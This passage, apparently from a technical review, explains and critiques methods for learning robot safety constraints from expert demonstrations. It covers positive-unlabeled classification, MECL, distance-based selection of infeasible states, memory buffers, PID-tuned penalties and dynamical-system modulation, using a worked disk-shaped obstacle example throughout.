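Part of the confusion comes from applying Elkan and Noto's rule to a different kind of data. They derived it for a single sample in which some of the positives are labeled, whereas here the expert's states and the policy's states come from separate sources. *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this difference matters in practice. Algorithms designed for separate samples became much less accurate when tested without adjustment on single-sample data.

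Wang and colleagues also point out that many PU studies tune their settings on examples with known negatives, which a real user wouldn't have. They propose a measure called proxy accuracy that needs only positive and unlabeled examples, plus an estimate of $\alpha$. For separate samples it equals

$$2\alpha \times (\text{share of demonstrated states permitted}) + (\text{share of policy states forbidden}).$$

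Choosing $d$ by proxy accuracy also relies on SCAR. In the three-place example, $\alpha$ is 0.8. A threshold of 0.1 classifies all three places correctly and gets a proxy accuracy of $1.6 \times 1 + 0.2 = 1.80$. A threshold of 0.2 wrongly forbids the stretch in front of the cups and gets $1.6 \times 0.9 + 0.7 = 2.14$. The worse constraint scores higher because the policy's many visits to that stretch are counted as a sign of danger.

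### Turning the constraint into a penalty

Once the threshold is set, the method trains the next policy with a penalty for entering forbidden states. Peng and Billard define an indicator $c_\theta(s)$ that is 1 for feasible states and 0 for infeasible ones, and then print the new reward as

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - w_p\, c_\theta(s),$$

where $w_p$ is a fixed penalty weight. This has the sign reversed, because it penalizes the permitted states. In the obstacle task, where $w_p$ was 1, the robot would lose one point for every step in permitted space and nothing for a step through the obstacle. The consistent form is

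$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - w_p\, I(s), \qquad I(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \zeta(s) \le d \ \text{(infeasible)} \\ 0 & \text{if } \zeta(s) > d \ \text{(feasible)}. \end{cases}$$

Peng and Billard define the indicator this way round in their August 2024 paper. Anyone implementing the July method from its formulas should use the same definition.

### How MECL treats states that both visit

The shifted classifier is one of several methods that learn a constraint by contrasting the expert's states with the policy's. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* still does so in 2025, with a classifier that separates the two as strongly as possible. MECL, the 2021 method of Anwar and colleagues, makes the same contrast with a different loss. It multiplies the scores along a trajectory, $\zeta(\tau) = \prod_t \zeta(s_t,a_t)$, to judge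 whether the whole trajectory is allowed. It then adjusts the network to make the demonstrations more probable, following the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\bigl[\nabla \log \zeta(\tau)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\bigl[\nabla \log \zeta(\tau)\bigr].$$

If all trajectories have the same length, the net effect at a single state is proportional to

$$\bigl(p_D(s) - p_P(s)\bigr)\,\nabla \log \zeta(s).$$

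The score rises where the expert visits more often than the policy and falls where the expert visits less often. MECL also adds a regularizer to the quantity it maximizes:

$$R = -\delta \sum_{\tau} \bigl|1 - \zeta(\tau)\bigr|.$$

Here $\delta$ is a weight that Anwar and colleagues set to 0.5 or 0.6, and it is unrelated to the expert's shortfall. The minus sign penalizes forbidding, so $R$ raises scores toward 1. The survey by Liu and colleagues omits the minus sign from the regularizer, which would reward forbidding as much as possible.

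At a state that the expert and the policy visit equally often, the two gradient terms cancel and the regularizer raises the score $\zeta(s)$ toward 1. However, Peng and Billard write in an appendix that MECL makes $\zeta(s)=0$ at a state that both visit, while a plain classifier gives 0.5. The value 0.5 agrees with the ratio of visits, but the zero contradicts MECL's formulas. It is probably a notation error, because the rest of their argument makes sense only if the zero refers to the cost, $1-\zeta(s)$.

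In August 2024, Peng and Billard criticized MECL on different grounds, arguing that it makes conflicting updates on states that both the demonstrations and the policy visit. They said these updates slow training and can mark demonstrated states as infeasible. Liu and colleagues repeat this in their survey. MECL's gradient supports a narrower version of the claim. Its two terms push a shared state's score in opposite directions, and with few trajectories they won't cancel exactly, so the score may drift at random. If the policy visits a safe state more often than the expert does, the score falls even though the state appears in a demonstration.

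Cross-entropy also has these two opposing pulls, but they balance at an intermediate score. If the policy visits a state 1.2 times as often as the expert, for example, the score settles at 0.45. The basic MECL gradient has no such balance point, so the score keeps falling until the policy goes elsewhere or the regularizer stops the decline. As written, the regularizer may be too weak to stop it on long trajectories, because its pull is proportional to $\zeta(\tau)$, the product of the step scores. If each of 200 steps scores 0.95, that product is about 0.00004.

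In practice, MECL makes several updates with trajectories from an older policy and reweights each step by $\zeta/\zeta_{\text{old}}$, where $\zeta_{\text{old}}$ is the score under which that policy trained. Ignoring the regularizer, this creates a temporary balance at

$$\zeta(s) = \zeta_{\text{old}}(s)\,\frac{p_D(s)}{p_P(s)}.$$

In the same example, the score would be multiplied by 0.83 each time MECL trained a new policy and reached this balance. If the pattern of visits stayed the same, a score that started at 1 would be below 0.5 after four rounds. The table compares the three methods, using ideal scores for the two classifiers.

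| How often the policy visits, relative to the expert | MECL (basic gradient) | Plain classifier, $d=0.5$ | Shifted classifier, $d=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally often | terms cancel; regularizer raises the score | 0.50, forbidden | 0.50, permitted |
| Twice as often | lowers the score | 0.33, forbidden | 0.33, permitted |
| Five times as often | lowers the score | 0.17, forbidden | 0.17, forbidden |
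| Only the policy visits | lowers the score | 0, forbidden | 0, forbidden |

The first row helps explain a disagreement about how well plain classification works. Anwar and colleagues reported that a plain classifier did much worse than MECL. Peng and Billard reran the original code on the simulated cheetah and found that both methods recovered the forbidden region about equally well. The plain classifier's policy earned less reward because of how the code turned scores into costs.

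Both methods gave the policy a cost based on $1-\zeta$, and a multiplier on this cost grew as long as the total cost exceeded the limit of zero. Under the plain classifier, even a policy that behaved exactly like the expert would score 0.5 and so continue to incur a cost. The multiplier therefore rose throughout training, until avoiding cost mattered far more than earning reward, whereas with MECL it leveled off.

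Peng and Billard then changed the plain classifier to assign a cost only when its score was below 0.2. The multiplier leveled off, and the reward eventually matched MECL's. The change both made the graded cost all-or-nothing and introduced the low threshold, so the test can't show how much each contributed. But it does show that a policy can earn little reward even when its constraint is as accurate as another method's.

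## Fitting the constraint from states far from every demonstration

In the three-place example, the shifted classifier forbade the safe stretch in front of the cups because the policy went there five times as often as the expert. Peng and Billard replaced the method because of problems like this. How an expert and a policy spread their visits over free space depends on the task, and a designer has little control over it. The weakness also appears outside robotics. The 2026 paper *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* presents a network that classifies new PU data without further training. It lists the network's reliance on SCAR as a limitation, which affects most SCAR-based methods when some positives are more likely to be labeled than others.

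The two-step method uses a state's distance from the demonstrations, regardless of how often the expert or the policy visited it. The stretch in front of the cups is no longer a problem because the expert went there, so its distance is zero no matter how many more times the policy visits.

### Scoring the policy's states

The method starts from the demonstrated states $\mathcal{D}$ and the states $\mathcal{P}$ on the trajectories that passed the policy filter. It gives each state in $\mathcal{P}$ a score equal to its mean distance from the $k$ nearest demonstrated states:

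$$S_{\mathcal{D}}(s) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{s' \in \mathrm{kNN}(s,\mathcal{D})} \lVert s - s' \rVert .$$

States that score above the distance threshold $d_r$ form the reliably infeasible set:

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\, s \in \mathcal{P} : S_{\mathcal{D}}(s) > d_r \,\}.$$

The other policy states stay out of training unless the expansion step described below adds them. Nobody has to decide whether they are safe.

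Bekker and Davis describe an earlier nearest-neighbor method that ranks the unlabeled examples and takes the most distant ones as negatives. This method always labels some examples negative, even if all of them are positive. A fixed distance cutoff can leave $\mathcal{R}$ empty, which is the right result for a policy that stays close to the expert.

The final version of the PUCL paper recommends a $k$ of 1 to 3, while the first version allowed up to 5. Both reaching tasks used 1. A small $k$ makes sense because the neighbors of a demonstrated state are mostly the states just before and after it on the same trajectory. Suppose the recording has one state every 5 cm and the policy lands exactly on one of them. With $k=1$ the state's score is 0, but with $k=3$ it is $(0+5+5)/3 \approx 3.3$ cm. A threshold of 3 cm would then mark a state the expert had visited as infeasible.

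The recording rate matters even with $k=1$. If two recorded states are 8 cm apart, the point halfway between them is 4 cm from both, so a 3 cm threshold would put it in $\mathcal{R}$ even though it lies on the expert's path.

### The disk example

Suppose the forbidden zone around one cup, seen from above, is a disk of radius 0.2 m centered at the origin. The arm has to move from $x=-1$ to $x=1$ along the x-axis. The expert follows the axis to $x=-0.4$, turns at a right angle, passes over the disk at height 0.3, comes back down at $x=0.4$ and continues along the axis. The policy has no information about the disk and goes straight through it.

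With $k=1$ and closely spaced recordings, a policy state at $(x,0)$ with $|x|<0.4$ scores

$$S_{\mathcal{D}}(x,0) = \min\bigl(0.4-|x|,\; 0.3\bigr).$$

The first term is the distance to the nearer vertical part of the detour, and the second is the distance to the top of the detour. The score is 0 everywhere else on the axis, because the expert also visited those states.

| $d_r$ | Policy states marked infeasible | Share of the policy's path | Compared with the disk |
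|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\lvert x\rvert < 0.40$ | 40% | everything the expert skipped |
| 0.12 | $\lvert x\rvert < 0.28$ | 28% | too tight |
| 0.20 | $\lvert x\rvert < 0.20$ | 20% | true width |
| 0.25 | $\lvert x\rvert < 0.15$ | 15% | too loose |
| 0.30 | none | 0% | misses the disk |

A threshold of 0.20 works here because the expert turns off the axis exactly 0.2 m before the disk. But the expert passes only 0.1 m above the top of the disk, so a policy state just inside the top scores about 0.1, and none of the positive thresholds in the table would select it. Lowering $d_r$ below 0.1 would select it, but would also select safe states on the axis out to $|x|=0.3$, because a single threshold can't match an expert whose clearance varies along the route.

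### Adding one state per trajectory

Peng and Billard noticed that the method can miss the true boundary where a demonstration passes closer to it than $d_r$. Their remedy is an expansion step. For each trajectory $\tau$ in $\mathcal{P}$, they find the state closest to $\mathcal{R}$ and add it:

$$\mathcal{R} \leftarrow \mathcal{R} \cup \Bigl\{ \arg\min_{s \in \tau} S_{\mathcal{R}}(s) \;:\; \tau \in \mathcal{P} \Bigr\}.$$

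Here $S_{\mathcal{R}}$ is the same kind of score, measured to $\mathcal{R}$ instead of $\mathcal{D}$. They expected the added states to lie between the current boundary and the true one.

As written, the step adds nothing for a trajectory that already has a state in $\mathcal{R}$. With $k=1$, that state is at distance zero from $\mathcal{R}$, so the minimum selects it again. In the disk example with $d_r=0.25$, the straight trajectory has states in $\mathcal{R}$, so the marked stretch stays at $|x|<0.15$.

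An implementation could search only the states outside $\mathcal{R}$. It would then add the next state beyond $|x|=0.15$, which is infeasible. But with $d_r=0.12$ it would add a state beyond $|x|=0.28$, further tightening a constraint that is already too tight.

As printed, the expansion step therefore acts only on trajectories that pass near the known region without entering it and still outperform the expert. For example, a path that rises in a straight line from the start to a height of 0.15 above the origin, then descends to the goal, is 2.022 m long. The shortest safe path around the disk is 2.040 m, so this path must contain an unsafe state. None of its states scores above 0.183, so with $d_r=0.20$ none enters $\mathcal{R}$. If a straight trajectory from the same round has put the stretch $|x|<0.20$ into $\mathcal{R}$, the expansion step also adds the state on this path that is closest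 to that stretch.

The step thus makes every filtered trajectory contribute at least one infeasible label. This partly restores the guarantee lost when the PU formulation treats states individually. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for controlling robots from language instructions, imposes the same requirement without a distance rule. A solver finds constraint parameters under which every lower-cost simulated trajectory violates the constraint in at least one state. The solver can choose the state because the designer has already supplied the constraint's mathematical form.

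Choosing by distance can select the wrong state, however. On the skirting path, the states closest to the marked stretch are at about $|x|=0.22$ and a height of 0.12, which puts them 0.25 m from the disk's center and makes them safe. The path's unsafe states are over the middle of the disk, where the path is highest and therefore farther from the axis. So the step would label a safe state infeasible and leave out the unsafe ones.

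It can also mislabel the expert's own states. Suppose one policy trajectory reproduces the demonstration exactly while another in the same round goes straight. The copy's return ties with the expert's, and the filter as printed keeps ties. All the copy's states score 0, so none is in $\mathcal{R}$, and the expansion step adds the copy's state closest to the straight trajectory's marked states. With $d_r=0.20$, that state is a corner of the detour at $x=\pm 0.4$, which the demonstrations label feasible. Changing the filter to require a strictly higher return would prevent this.

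Finally, the formula fails if $\mathcal{R}$ is empty, because there is nothing to measure distance to. This can happen when every trajectory in a round avoids the region. A simple fix would be to also measure distance to infeasible states stored from earlier rounds.

### Training the classifier

The second step is ordinary classification. The demonstrated states are examples of feasible states, and the infeasible examples are those in $\mathcal{R}$ together with the memory buffer $\mathcal{B}$, which holds infeasible states from earlier rounds. With $N$ feasible and $M$ infeasible examples, the cross-entropy loss is

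$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N+M}\left[\,\sum_{s \in \mathcal{D}} \log \zeta(s) \;+ \sum_{s \in \mathcal{R} \cup \mathcal{B}} \log\bigl(1-\zeta(s)\bigr)\right].$$

Peng and Billard mistakenly print a minus sign between the two sums in the loss. Minimizing that loss would push the network's scores for infeasible states toward 1, so the trained network would permit every state, and the loss could fall without limit. Their July 2024 paper has the correct sign.

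The decision threshold returns to 0.5 because the method no longer trains on many wrong labels that a lower threshold has to offset. Except in the expansion step, a state that both the expert and the policy visited receives only the feasible label. Peng and Billard claim that the method therefore won't misclassify demonstrated states as infeasible. This labeling removes the main cause of that error, but a network can still misclassify a demonstrated state if an infeasible example is nearby.

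This loss divides both sums by the total number of examples, whereas the July loss averaged the two sets separately. If the buffer grows from 500 states to 5,000 while the demonstrations stay at 500, the infeasible class's share of the total weight rises from 50% to 91%. The extra weight matters most in the gap between the two classes, where it can push the boundary toward the demonstrations.

That gap is as wide as the distance threshold. In the disk example with $d_r=0.20$, the infeasible labels end at $|x|=0.20$ and the feasible ones begin at $|x|=0.40$. Any boundary in between fits both sets of labels, so the network's interpolation determines how far the constraint extends beyond the infeasible ones. If the network's score crosses 0.5 halfway, the constraint ends at $|x|=0.30$, which is 0.1 m too wide on each side although every label is correct. Raising the threshold to $d_r=0.25$ leaves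 too little of the disk labeled infeasible, but a halfway boundary would lie at $|x|=0.275$ and still enclose the disk's full width on the axis.

The network has even less data away from the axis. The policy's states form a single line through the disk, with demonstrated states to the left, to the right and above. There is no data below the axis, so the network may forbid a region that extends far past the bottom of the disk.

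### Choosing the distance and the threshold

This approach assumes that distance between states is meaningful, which is true for a constraint on position. Every dimension is in meters, so Peng and Billard use Euclidean distance in physical units, and $d_r$ is a length the designer can picture. They set $d_r$ to 0.12 in the 2D reaching task and 0.03 in the 3D one.

Standardizing such data (subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation) would distort the geometry. In the disk example, $x$ varies about four times as much as $y$ along the demonstration, so after standardizing, a vertical centimeter would count about four times as much as a horizontal one, even though the disk is equally wide in both directions.

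When states mix positions, angles and velocities, there is no natural way to compare a meter with a radian per second. Standardizing the dimensions is a reasonable way to keep one from dominating just because its numbers are larger, but $d_r$ then loses its physical meaning. Peng and Billard choose $d_r$ by percentile instead. They guess what share of an unconstrained policy's states are infeasible, then set $d_r$ so that this share scores above it.

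In the disk example, the correct guess is 20%, because the disk covers 0.4 m of a 2 m path. That guess gives $d_r=0.20$. Guessing 28% gives 0.12, the too-tight setting, and guessing 15% gives 0.25, the too-loose setting. The correct share also depends on the task. If the start and goal were twice as far apart, with the same disk and the same detour, it would be 10%.

For the simulated cheetah, Peng and Billard guessed that about 80% of the unconstrained policy's states were infeasible, which led to $d_r=2.6$. The guess is plausible for a robot that crosses the line at $x=-3$ early and keeps running. But a distance of 2.6 is not especially large in 18 standardized dimensions, since a difference of 0.61 standard deviations in each dimension is enough to reach it. A cheetah on the permitted side of the line with its legs in an unusual position could exceed the threshold. Conversely, if a state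 beyond the line matches a demonstrated one except that it is two standard deviations farther along $x$, it scores at most 2.0 with $k=1$ and is not selected.

Some PU methods use the labeled examples to set the cutoff. Bekker and Davis describe one that hides a few labeled positives, called spies, among the unlabeled examples and trains a classifier to treat that whole set as negative. Unlabeled examples count as reliable negatives only if the classifier rates them less likely to be positive than every spy. A designer could similarly leave out one demonstration and measure how far its states lie from the other demonstrations. A $d_r$ below the largest of these distances would mark known safe states as infeasible. But Bekker and Davis warn that the spy technique needs enough labeled examples, and the 2D reaching task had only four demonstrations.

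Peng and Billard admit that choosing $d_r$ can be tricky, but argue that some parameter like it is unavoidable because infinitely many constraints fit the same data. Most other methods favor small constraints, while the two-step method lets the user make part of the choice by setting $d_r$. Setting it higher means assuming that less of the space the expert didn't visit is forbidden. How much the results change with $d_r$ is an empirical question.

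### Why separable classes are not enough

Peng and Billard justify the two-step approach by separability, which any deterministic constraint satisfies. But separability implies only that a correct classifier exists, not that states far from the demonstrations are infeasible. According to Bekker and Davis, two-step methods assume both separability and smoothness, which amounts to assuming that all positives resemble the labeled ones and that negatives are very different from them.

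The disk example satisfies separability, because distance from the origin separates the classes perfectly, but the distance rule still fails. A later policy could safely go around the other side of the disk, with a right-angled detour at a depth of 0.25. On this route, the state directly below the center is 0.47 m from the nearest demonstrated state, while the center itself is only 0.30 m from its nearest demonstrated state. The method therefore rates the safe state as more infeasible than the center, and no value of $d_r$ can mark the center without also marking the safe state.

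The policy filter keeps such a route out of the unlabeled data only if its margin reflects how far the expert is from optimal. The expert's path is 2.6 m long, about 27% longer than the shortest safe one. The route below is 2.5 m long. With a margin of zero, as in the 2D reaching task, it enters the unlabeled data because it is shorter than the demonstration. The sound cutoff divides the demonstration's length by $1+\delta$, so a margin of 28% would keep only paths shorter than $2.6/1.28 \approx 2.03$ m and exclude this route.

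Even a perfect filter leaves some errors. For example, a path that descends in a straight line to 0.19 below the origin and rises again to the goal is 2.036 m long. This is just shorter than the shortest safe path, so it correctly counts as unsafe. The path is inside the disk only for $|x|$ below about 0.11, but with $d_r=0.20$ the method marks every state with $|x|$ below about 0.26. More than half of the marked stretch is safe, because the threshold that was exactly right for the straight path is too small for this one.

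Instead of SCAR, the method needs coverage, meaning that the demonstrations must pass within $d_r$ of every safe place that the filtered trajectories visit. This is often a weaker requirement, since one visit is enough and the proportions of visits don't matter. But the assumption fails whenever the policy finds a safe route that the expert had no reason to take. In the disk example, a second demonstration that passed below the disk would help a great deal.

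Evidence of infeasibility can also come from states close to the demonstrations. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* takes short windows of an expert's trajectory, adds random noise to the controls and simulates the result in a learned model of the robot. It keeps the variations that earn more reward than the expert's controls would from the same starting state, including an estimate of the reward after the window ends. If the expert is optimal and the model and the estimate are exact, each of these variations contains at least one infeasible state.

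We can't tell from that argument which state is infeasible, so the method raises the average constraint value along the whole variation. The 2026 paper supports this choice with tests in which many states on the selected variations were infeasible. Its approach avoids treating every state far from the demonstrations as unsafe, but it depends more heavily on a near-optimal expert. In the disk example, cutting the corners of the right-angled detour would shorten the path without entering the disk, and the method would treat those safe shortcuts as violations.

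### Replacing distance with a Gaussian mixture

Peng and Billard also tried a variant, GPUCL, that selects infeasible states by probability. It fits a Gaussian mixture model, which is a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the demonstrated states:

$$p(s) = \sum_{j} w_j \, \mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_j, \Sigma_j).$$

Each component has a weight $w_j$, a center $\mu_j$ and a covariance $\Sigma_j$ that sets its width and orientation. The policy's states with the lowest probability under this model become the reliably infeasible set, and the rest of the method stays the same.

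GPUCL did worse than PUCL in both reaching tasks. Peng and Billard suggest that the demonstrations, 4 in 2D and 10 in 3D, were too few to fit a good model of the expert's behavior. A poor model can give its highest probability to an infeasible state. In the disk example, a distribution with a single component is centered on the average of the demonstrated states. The expert's path bends around the disk, so if these states are evenly spaced, their average lies inside the disk, at $x=0$ and a height of about 0.13.

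More components can follow the bend more closely, but fitting each one takes more data. In two dimensions, each has two parameters for its center, three for its covariance and one for its weight. Successive states on a trajectory are nearly the same, so hundreds of recorded states from four demonstrations carry much less information than hundreds of independent ones.

A probability model also makes visit frequency matter again. If the expert moves quickly through a safe passage, the recording contains few states there, so the model gives the passage a low probability. But the nearest-neighbor score stays low there as long as the recorded states are close enough together. Peng and Billard did not test which of these problems caused the weaker results.

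## Repeating policy learning and constraint fitting

A single fit is rarely enough, because the first policy goes straight to the target and its trajectories cover only the states along that line. Both PU methods therefore alternate between training a policy under the current constraint and refitting the constraint with that policy's trajectories. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still uses this structure, with an outer step for the constraint and an inner step for the policy.

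### Three rounds with the disk

The two-step algorithm of Peng and Billard begins with an untrained policy, an untrained constraint network and an empty memory buffer. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Train the policy for a fixed number of steps under the current constraint, continuing from the previous round's policy.
2. Run it from the starting point of each demonstration.
3. Keep the trajectories that pass the policy filter.
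4. Select the reliably infeasible states and fit the constraint to them, the stored states and the demonstrations.
5. Add the selected states to the buffer.

The July method differs in the last two steps. It trains on every state of the filtered trajectories and stores only some of them.

The disk example shows how the rounds build on each other. Suppose the distance threshold is $d_r = 0.12$ and the filter margin is 28%, so only paths shorter than 2.03 m count as evidence. Suppose also that the fitted boundary always falls halfway between the infeasible examples and the demonstration, and that the network forbids so much space below the disk that the shortest way around is over the top.

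In the first round, the policy goes straight through the disk, ignoring any arbitrary places that the untrained network may forbid. The path is 2.00 m long and passes the filter, so the method marks its states with $|x|<0.28$ as infeasible. On the vertical line through the disk's center, the nearest infeasible example is at height 0 and the demonstration is at 0.30, so the new boundary is at 0.15, below the true top of the disk at 0.20.

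In the second round, the policy takes the shortest permitted route, which just clears a height of 0.15. This path is about 2.02 m long, so it also passes the filter. Its highest point is 0.15 m from the demonstration, which is more than $d_r$, so the method marks that point infeasible. The point is inside the disk, but some of the states marked infeasible on either side of it are safe. The boundary above the center rises to about 0.225.

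Any route over that boundary is at least 2.05 m long. The filter therefore rejects the third policy's path, and this task provides no more evidence. With a margin of zero, the filter would have accepted the path, and the next fit could have pushed the boundary further into safe space.

The second round improved the top of the constraint but not its sides. On the axis, the constraint still extends to $|x|=0.34$, well beyond the true 0.20. Later rounds can't supply evidence that the extra space is safe, because feasible labels come only from the demonstrations.

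### Why new trajectories gather near the boundary

The shortest route around a forbidden region runs along its edge. A policy trained under the current constraint will therefore produce most of its new trajectories near that constraint's boundary, where the method needs data to correct it. Peng and Billard give this as their main reason for repeating policy learning and constraint fitting in rounds.

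The alternative is to generate all the trajectories at the start, as Chou and colleagues did in 2018 with hit-and-run sampling. Training is more stable because the data never change, but the first batch has to cover every place that will matter later. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) add in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that sampling uniformly from the full set of better trajectories is hard in a high-dimensional problem. Their method also works in rounds and needs only a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to find such trajectories.

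Working in rounds requires a lot of policy training, during which the policy repeatedly breaks the true constraint. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* criticizes both the amount of training and the risk. Its method varies the expert's controls in a learned model and trains no policy until the constraint is finished. In its locomotion tests, the constraint learner used 50,000 recorded steps from experts, while the competing methods also received 200,000 steps from policies that might have been unsafe. However, the variations stay close to the demonstrations regardless of where the current boundary is, and their quality depends on how accurate the learned model is away from the expert's path.

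### Constraint forgetting

Working in rounds also creates a problem that Peng and Billard call constraint forgetting. In their example, the first policy cuts through the left part of a rectangular obstacle, and the method learns that this part is infeasible. The second policy avoids that part, so the new trajectories contain no data there. But each update changes weights that affect the network's scores everywhere, so the network can go back to classifying the left part as feasible.

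By the third round, the policy almost matches the demonstrations. The two then pull the classifier in opposite directions on the states they share, which has a nearly random effect on the rest of the space.

The loss functions suggest that noise is not the only cause of forgetting. If the policy visits the same states as the expert, equally often, the ideal score for each is 0.5. A network that outputs 0.5 everywhere fits these data perfectly, and with a threshold of 0.2 it permits every state. In the two-step method, the set of reliably infeasible states would be empty, so a network that outputs 1 everywhere would perfectly fit the remaining feasible examples. Without stored data, once the policy has learned to avoid the obstacle, the training data no longer contain evidence that it exists.

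Peng and Billard observed this with MECL, which samples only from its latest policy. In their Point-Obstacle task, a point robot has to get around an irregular obstacle made of a rectangle and a circle. By round 18, MECL's learned constraint covered most of the obstacle. By round 26, the policy was close to the demonstrations, and the learned constraint no longer covered part of the obstacle. In round 30, the policy moved the robot left and violated the true constraint.

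Grid-based methods do not have this problem. Scobee and Sastry's method, for instance, never removes a forbidden state from its list. For a neural network, one remedy would be to run several different strategies in every round, so that some trajectories keep visiting the old regions. Peng and Billard consider this difficult because the usual policy only adds Gaussian noise to a single preferred action, which doesn't produce enough variety, so they store old data instead.

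### What the two buffers keep

After each fit, the method takes the policy states it has just classified as infeasible and stores the fraction $1/N_m$ with the lowest scores $\zeta$ in the July buffer. Peng and Billard kept half of these states in the circle task, a third in Point-Obstacle and a fifth in the ant task. They found that storing only the selected states worked better than storing whole trajectories, which can make the forbidden region too large and takes more memory.

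The two-step method stores all reliably infeasible states from every round, including those from the expansion step. Most of these states have already passed a distance test, so there is less need to select among them.

Peng and Billard tested the effect of the July buffer by running the method with and without it, five times each. They compared the intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true infeasible regions divided by their combined extent. Without the buffer, the IoU on Point-Obstacle kept oscillating after about 2 million training steps. In the ant task the buffer made little difference, probably because the constraint there is a single flat wall. All the runs on a task used the same demonstrations, and repeats differed only in the networks' starting weights, so the test doesn't show how much the benefit depends on the demonstrations. The August paper has no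 such test of the buffer that keeps everything.

The August algorithm never removes a state from that buffer. This appears to be a weakness, based on an analysis of the algorithm rather than an experiment. Suppose a poor early policy takes a safe route far from the demonstrations and the route passes the filter. Its states enter the buffer as infeasible and remain there in every later fit. Later visits to those states can't correct the label, because the algorithm never labels a policy's states feasible.

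Checking the stored states against $d_r$ again wouldn't help either, because their distances to the demonstrations change only if the demonstrations do. If the designer adds a demonstration that passes through the place, the network receives both labels for it. The designer would then have to delete the stored states close to the new demonstration. The July buffer doesn't delete anything either, but it is less likely to store a doubtful state.

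In each round, Kim and colleagues fit the constraint that best separates the expert from all the policies trained so far, not just the latest one. Every earlier policy therefore continues to influence the constraint, and the researchers don't have to choose which individual states to save.

### Training the policy with a penalty

The algorithm can obtain its policy in two ways. One is constrained reinforcement learning with the penalty weight $w_p$. In July, Peng and Billard fixed this weight by hand at 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2 for the circle, obstacle and ant tasks. If a fixed weight is too small, the policy gains more reward from a shortcut than it loses in penalties, so it keeps crossing a region that the constraint already forbids. The new trajectories then provide little information about the boundary.

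In August, they let a PID controller adjust the weight. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms that engineers combine to keep a quantity such as temperature near a target. Here the quantity is the policy's cost $J_k$ in round $k$, which measures how much it enters forbidden states, and the target is a limit $b$. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, compute

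$$\Delta_k = J_k - b, \qquad I_k = \max(0,\, I_{k-1} + \Delta_k), \qquad \partial_k = \max(0,\, J_k - J_{k-1}),$$

$$w_p = \max(0,\; K_P\,\Delta_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k).$$

The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ set the strength of the three terms. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, this is the ordinary Lagrange multiplier method, whose weight depends only on the accumulated excess $I_k$. That weight responds slowly, so it is still low when violations begin. By the time the policy satisfies the constraint, the weight may be so large that the policy becomes too conservative. Stooke and colleagues saw costs overshoot or oscillate in this way in most of the simulated tasks they tried.

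The delay matters because each refit can suddenly forbid the policy's current route. Suppose the limit is 1 forbidden step per trajectory and a new constraint puts 21 steps in forbidden space. As the policy adapts, the count falls to 11 and then to 1. With $K_I = 0.01$ alone, the weight goes from 0.2 to 0.3 and stays there. Adding $K_P = 0.1$ makes the weight 2.2, then 1.3, then 0.3, so it is large at first and shrinks as the violations decrease.

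The limit $b$ should be slightly above zero. With $b=0$, the accumulated excess can never fall, and the weight can keep rising, as it did for the plain classifier on the simulated cheetah.

The controller may not help on every task. *Saute RL* (2022) compared it with the plain multiplier and found no significant difference, even after considerable tuning. In one of its driving tasks, the average safety cost during training was 13.7 with the controller and 16.7 without it.

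### Steering around the constraint without training

The other way to get a policy is dynamical system modulation. It starts from a nominal velocity that leads straight to the goal and bends it near the boundary, so there is no policy to train. Peng and Billard write the nominal velocity as $A(s)(s-s_g)$, where $s_g$ is the goal, and set $A$ to the identity matrix in their experiments. As written, this velocity points away from the goal. *From Obstacle Avoidance To Motion Learning Using Local Rotation of Dynamical Systems* (2022) gives the usual form, $-k(s-s_g)$ with a positive $k$.

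Modulation multiplies this velocity by a matrix $M(s) = E(s)\,D(s)\,E(s)^{-1}$. The factor $E^{-1}$ splits the velocity into one part toward a reference point inside the obstacle and other parts along the obstacle's surface, whose orientation comes from the gradient of $\zeta$. Then $D$ scales the parts, and $E$ puts them back together. The scaling factors are

$$\lambda_{\text{toward}} = 1 - \frac{1}{\Gamma(s)}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{along}} = 1 + \frac{1}{\Gamma(s)}, \qquad \Gamma(s) = 1 + 10\,\bigl(\zeta(s)-0.5\bigr)^{0.2}.$$

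On the boundary, $\zeta = 0.5$ and $\Gamma = 1$, so the velocity toward the obstacle is multiplied by 0 and the arm can only slide along the surface. At $\zeta = 0.6$,

$$\Gamma = 1 + 10 \times 0.1^{0.2} \approx 7.31, \qquad \lambda_{\text{toward}} \approx 1 - 0.137 = 0.863,$$

which leaves about 86% of the velocity toward the obstacle.

| Score $\zeta$ | $\Gamma$ | Velocity toward the obstacle | Velocity along its surface |
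|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0% | 200% |
| 0.51 | 4.98 | 80% | 120% |
| 0.60 | 7.31 | 86% | 114% |
| 1.00 | 9.71 | 90% | 110% |

Almost all the braking happens at scores between 0.50 and 0.51. In continuous motion the arm still can't cross the boundary, but in a simulator with discrete time steps, a single step could carry it across from a state where it still has 80% of its speed. Below 0.5, the formula takes a fractional power of a negative number, so an implementation needs a separate rule for an arm that has crossed the boundary. The modulation also never switches off completely, since $\Gamma$ cannot exceed 9.71. *Avoiding Dense and Dynamic Obstacles in Enclosed Spaces* (2021) applies modulation to a robot inside a walled space. Its $\Gamma$ is also 1 at the wall but grows to infinity at an interior reference point, where the robot moves exactly as it would without the wall.

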